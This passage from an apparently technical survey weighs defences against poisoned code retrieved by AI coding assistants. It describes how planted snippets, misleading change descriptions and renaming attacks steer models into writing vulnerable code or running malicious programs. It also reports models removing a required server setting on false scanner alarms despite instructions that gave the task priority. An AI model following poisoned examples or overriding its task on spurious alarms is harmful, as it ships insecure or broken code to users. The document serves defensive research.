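This is only an illustration, because all the rates come from other datasets. The first two rows describe Python code that a model generated, while the poisoned entries are in Java and C. The third row probably overstates how well dependence analysis would perform. Yu and colleagues gave the tools complete projects, told them which type of weakness to look for, and counted only alarms that passed through the relevant code. A filter on isolated functions would have none of these advantages.

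Even so, modest improvements are unlikely to change the pattern much. The language model's measured rate of wrongly flagging good entries was 22.9%. For half of its alarms to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, or about 60 of the 12,053 good entries.

Better rules can remove many false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined 500 false alarms in Java code and wrote refinements that eliminated 409 of them, but also discarded 7 of 56 correct alarms. At those rates, the third row would shrink to about 62 correct alarms and 285 false ones, a precision of about 18%. That is a large improvement, though the refinements were tested on the same alarms they were tuned to. One refinement dismisses alarms in tests, examples and demonstrations. This makes sense for a team scanning its own product, but an assistant may retrieve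 that kind of code as a model to follow.

### Origin and version history

A check on origin tests whether the code came from someone the project trusts, and it doesn't require analyzing the code. It could stop the outside attacker whom Gadey and colleagues assume, unless the curator had already approved the poisoned source. It wouldn't stop the attacker whom Štorek and colleagues study, who has permission to change the project.

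*EVOMAL* describes a harder case, in which the coding agent itself writes the harmful program and saves it for reuse. The recorded author is then the trusted assistant, so a filter that accepted everything from the agent would accept the program too.

Version history can direct a reviewer's attention to recent changes, but the date of a change and the account that made it are better evidence than the contributor's explanation. Liu and Gao cite an attack in which misleading descriptions of proposed changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI code reviewers. No published test measures how well either the recorded dates and accounts or the contributors' explanations identify poisoned snippets.

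### Security guidance in the prompt

CodeGuarder, introduced in *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the retrieved code unchanged and adds security advice. Its developers, who include all four researchers behind the first study of poisoned code retrieval, used a language model to turn thousands of known vulnerabilities into short entries. Each entry describes what the vulnerable code was for, why it was vulnerable and how its programmers fixed it, with code examples of the flaw and the fix.

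When a request arrives, CodeGuarder splits it into smaller tasks, such as reserving memory and copying text into it, and retrieves the closest entries for each. It then gives each task a risk score by adding up weights for its entries. The weights reflect how often language models make each type of mistake, so an entry about null pointers (references to memory that isn't there) counts for 0.40 and an entry about a type missing from the list for 0.01. The entries for the five riskiest tasks go into the prompt:

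prompt = request + retrieved code + Σ (task + its security entries)

The retrieved code is still in that sum, poison included. The method relies on good advice outweighing a bad example.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, with five poisoned snippets added for each request, guidance raised the share of secure outputs from 50.6% to 66.5% on average across four models. That is better than the 60.8% the models achieved with a clean knowledge base and no guidance. The paper reports a 31.53% improvement, which is relative; the absolute difference is about 16 percentage points. An output counted as secure if a rule-based scanner flagged nothing in it.

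Gadey and colleagues then tested CodeGuarder on their 85 attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |

The retriever still passed 84 of the 85 poisoned functions to Code Llama, so nearly all of the improvement came from the model being less affected by them. CodeGuarder prevented 19 of the 79 successful attacks, while a perfect filter that replaced every poisoned function with its safe version would have prevented about 54. The guidance also raised average tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236 and the waiting time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

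The benefit varied a lot by weakness. For Qwen, successful cross-site scripting attacks fell from 6 of 10 to 1, but code injection fell only from 10 to 9. Lin and colleagues had found CodeGuarder weak on two common web flaws, preventing 8% of path traversal cases (the `..` problem in the picture program) and 5% of cross-site scripting cases. The cross-site scripting figure comes from just 13 cases, all in JavaScript, which their security entries didn't cover. The weights may also have contributed, since they favour memory errors and neither web flaw is on the list.

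*SEEK* (2026) describes RESCUE, another system that retrieves security knowledge in a similar way. Yu and colleagues' source-sink slicing is closer to a dependence filter. It follows data from untrusted input to sensitive operations in the project and adds the checks it finds along the way to the prompt, so it uses the graph to supply good code rather than to remove bad code.

They asked six models to rewrite a missing piece of code in each of their 145 tasks, then ran functional tests and a real exploit. When the models were given only the file being edited, 12.6% of the outputs worked and resisted the exploit. CodeGuarder raised this to 16.8% and slicing to 18.1%, but only the gain from slicing was statistically significant. CodeGuarder did slightly better on memory errors, where general advice applies to any program. Slicing did better on access control, with 9.3% against 3.1%, because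 the rules about who may do what exist only in the project. Taint analysis can't detect that the invoice function lacks a permission check, but a slice could show the model how the rest of the application performs one. These tests involved no deliberate poisoning. Slicing also needs the surrounding project, so it would be of little use for an external collection of single functions.

### Scanning the finished code

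A scan of the output can catch flaws regardless of how they got there. These include flaws that no filter on the input could prevent, such as those that models produce from safe examples and those that result from harmless renaming.

Finding the flaws is the hard part. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs written by three models. On one set of tasks, the tools flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. On another set, which its makers chose because such tools flag the solutions, they flagged 80% to 94% of the working but insecure programs. But they flagged secure programs in that set almost as readily. Of the flagged programs, 48% to 61% were insecure, compared with 46% to 58% of all working programs.

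Tools that trace data do better, but Yu and colleagues' CodeQL and Joern searches still missed 40% of the generated programs that their exploits broke, compared with 17% of the original vulnerable versions. Some of the misses were off-by-one errors in limits. The searches also flagged 27% of the generated programs that withstood the exploit, though some of these may have had other flaws.

Developers can feed an analyser's alarm back to the model and ask it to correct the code. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, doing this during generation raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4% on the tasks most favourable to the tools. When the same model criticised its own work without an analyser, the share reached 63.5%, but this used about ten times as many tokens. The other two models did not improve significantly with the analyser.

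Models can also act on false alarms. In one test, the task required a server to accept connections from other machines, and Semgrep flagged the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which usually made the server unreachable, even though their instructions gave the task priority.

### What to do with a flagged snippet

The simplest response to flagged code is to block it. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* recommends deleting the whole flagged training sample, because removing only the suspicious token would leave the attacker's intended behaviour in place. The same reasoning applies to a retrieved function whose flaw is a missing check.

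Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest how much blocking retrieved code could help or hurt. Adding one insecure example to a prompt that already contained the right safeguard raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, while adding unrelated code of the same length raised it by 0.6. Removing part of the safeguard lowered the share of secure code by 3.9 to 8.1 points. A filter that wrongly blocks the snippet containing the safeguard can therefore do about as much damage as one that lets an insecure example through. Most safe snippets don't contain anything as important as that safeguard, but a filter with a 22.9% false-alarm rate would block many of them.

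A check also has to block poisoned code before the agent runs it. In *EVOMAL*, a check made when the agent saved its program came too late in 49 of 153 cases, because the agent had already run the code and the code had contacted the attacker's server.

A gentler response than blocking a flagged snippet is to lower its rank, so that the assistant uses it only if nothing better is available. A false alarm would then do less harm. Nobody seems to have tested this on flagged code, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, a planted snippet ranked first for only 16% of the targeted requests. The share of vulnerable outputs from GPT-4o was still 21 percentage points higher than under BadCode, which hardly ever got its poison into the prompt. Snippets in lower positions must have caused some of that difference, unless the judge's errors did. The same was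 true in only one of the other five settings, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that moving a snippet from first place to fifth may not help much if the model still receives ten. Down-ranking is certain to work only when it pushes the snippet out of the prompt, which has the same effect as blocking it.

The third option is human review. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the language model's 2,821 alarms in the illustration would take about 235 hours. Reviewing Bandit's 765 would take about 64 hours but find far less poison. People also disagree about what counts as secure. When Lunghi and colleagues asked two engineers with seven and eight years of experience to judge 50 generated programs, the engineers agreed on 33. One considered 30 secure and the other 17. Review is more practical for the few snippets in a single request, or for new additions to a collection, than for everything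 already in it.

Yu and colleagues recommend, but did not test, checking retrieved examples for the necessary safeguards before a model uses them as templates. They argue that the static analysers many teams already run are good enough for this, and write that an example "only needs to be flagged, not proven insecure". This is persuasive when the assistant can choose another equally useful example, but less so when the flagged function is the only one in the project that shows how to do the job.

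*CodeSentinel* (2026) instead cleans the suspicious parts of a snippet, for example by removing comments or replacing misleading names. It changes only the copy that the model receives, not the project's files. In its stricter mode, it rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. Its average F1 score for marking the right parts of the code was 0.80 across six types of attack, compared with 0.30 for a method labelled KBC, presumably KillBadCode. It also scored 0.80 on XOXO, the renaming attack that no dependence graph can reveal. However, this cleaning wouldn't repair a function that opens a file without checking its name, and Gadey and colleagues' attacks worked almost as well without their false comments.
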